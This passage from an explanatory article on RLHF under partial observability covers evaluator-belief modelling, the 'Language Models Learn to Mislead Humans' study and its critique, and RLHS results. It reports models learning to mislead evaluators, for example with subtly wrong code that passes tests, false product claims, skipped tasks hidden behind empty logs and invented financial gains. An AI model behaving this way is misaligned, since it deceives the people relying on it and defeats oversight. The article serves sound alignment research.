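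The two requirements conflict. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the evaluator's beliefs, but a model that covers them always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand that should press a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator sees the grid only from below and can't distinguish a scene from its upside-down mirror image. The feedback is ambiguous if the model allows a different reward for every arrangement. Requiring rotated and mirrored scenes to have the same reward removes the ambiguity, and the model still covers an evaluator who doesn't care about orientation.

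For realistic tasks, they suggest building the covering model from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, such as language models:

1. A capable model reads each complete episode. Its internal activity stands for the actual strengths of the features.
2. A version of the model that understands only what the evaluator understands reads what the evaluator saw. Its activity stands for the believed strengths.
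3. The software finds a set of weights for which the weighted sum of the second version's activity matches the evaluator's judgements.
4. It applies the same weights to the first model's activity to score complete episodes, and trains the agent on these scores.

The method can work without naming the evaluator's features, as long as there is a linear translation from the networks' activity to those features that is correct for both the actual and the believed strengths. This is plausible for the actual strengths, because linear methods have extracted readable concepts from language models.

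Lang and Forré regard the second step as the most speculative. They suggest prompting or fine-tuning the model to think like a typical human evaluator, but this might change what the model writes without changing its internal activity. In earlier studies, researchers could sometimes tell from a model's activity whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. Lang and Forré also suggest using a copy of the model from partway through training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as a person. That seems optimistic, since a partly trained model could easily miss different things than a person does.

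The remaining idea applies when the evaluator's only problem is missing information. The software can then use the same model twice, giving it only the log when fitting the weights and the complete episode when scoring the agent. This is nearly ordinary RLHF, but it avoids attributing the evaluator's judgement to facts they never saw. The benefit depends on the weights carrying over from logs to complete episodes. If the model also scored the agent from logs alone, training would again reward the agent for looking good in the log. Lang and Forré suggest testing this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the experimenter knows.

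### How often feedback teaches agents to mislead

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known experiment on this problem. People had three to ten minutes to judge a language model's answers to questions about long stories, or its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing them that it was right, but not at doing the tasks. In programming, it learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

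*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the original study's code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never received the stories. Accuracy stayed around 50% during training in the original set-up. With the full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes, training raised it from 49% to 72%.

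This weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary training, although Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one setting and did not repeat the part with human judges. They don't dispute that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings.

The corrected result fits Lang and colleagues' theory in one respect, because the agent improved once the evaluator could see what made an answer right. But when Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again and kept the newer model, the agent learned very little and didn't become more misleading. So hiding information from an evaluator doesn't always produce deception, and may just make the feedback useless.

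### Showing evaluators more

Modelling the evaluator's belief is unnecessary if the belief can be made accurate. In the NumPy example, a single log line confirming success would make it accurate. The evaluator could then distinguish a quiet installation from a skipped one, and the agent would have no reason to skip the job or produce pages of text.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to beliefs about the future. A shopping assistant can earn a good rating by falsely telling a customer that a television has the required 8K resolution, because the customer rates the conversation before the television arrives. The method shows the evaluator a simulated outcome, such as whether the product meets the requirement, before asking for a rating. The simulation runs separately from the conversation, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by describing the product more favourably.

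A language model served as the evaluator during training, and 200 people then tried the resulting assistants. True utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
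| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so nobody could have used them to tell which assistant was misleading its customers. This is strong evidence for showing evaluators more information, and it comes from real people, unlike the evidence for the belief matrix. But the missing information was a single, easily revealed fact. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so the method as tested can't expose an assistant that talks customers out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues also expect long chains of consequences to need a more elaborate simulation.

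When there is too much to show, the evaluator could question the agent instead. Asking "Did you install NumPy?" takes less time than reading a thousand lines of log and doesn't require modeling the evaluator's belief. But the answer is also an observation, and this time the agent produces it. An agent that learns from approval has the same incentive to give a reassuring answer as it had to leave the log empty. Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world. They give the example of a system that manages someone's savings and reports gains that don't exist.

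Researchers have tried to get around this by reading what a model knows from its internal activity, but Lang and colleagues describe the general problem as unsolved. Another approach is to have a second system criticise the first. According to Lang and Forré, critiques written by language models have helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, though the evaluator must then decide whether to trust the critic.

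A safeguard that takes less work is to inspect a small share of episodes completely and judge the rest from logs or answers. Lang and colleagues mention mixing the two kinds of evaluation as an alternative to modelling beliefs. The complete inspections would also show how often an empty log means the task succeeded. To specify B, the designer needs to know what the evaluator believes on seeing an empty log, and could ask the evaluator to guess what happened before revealing it.
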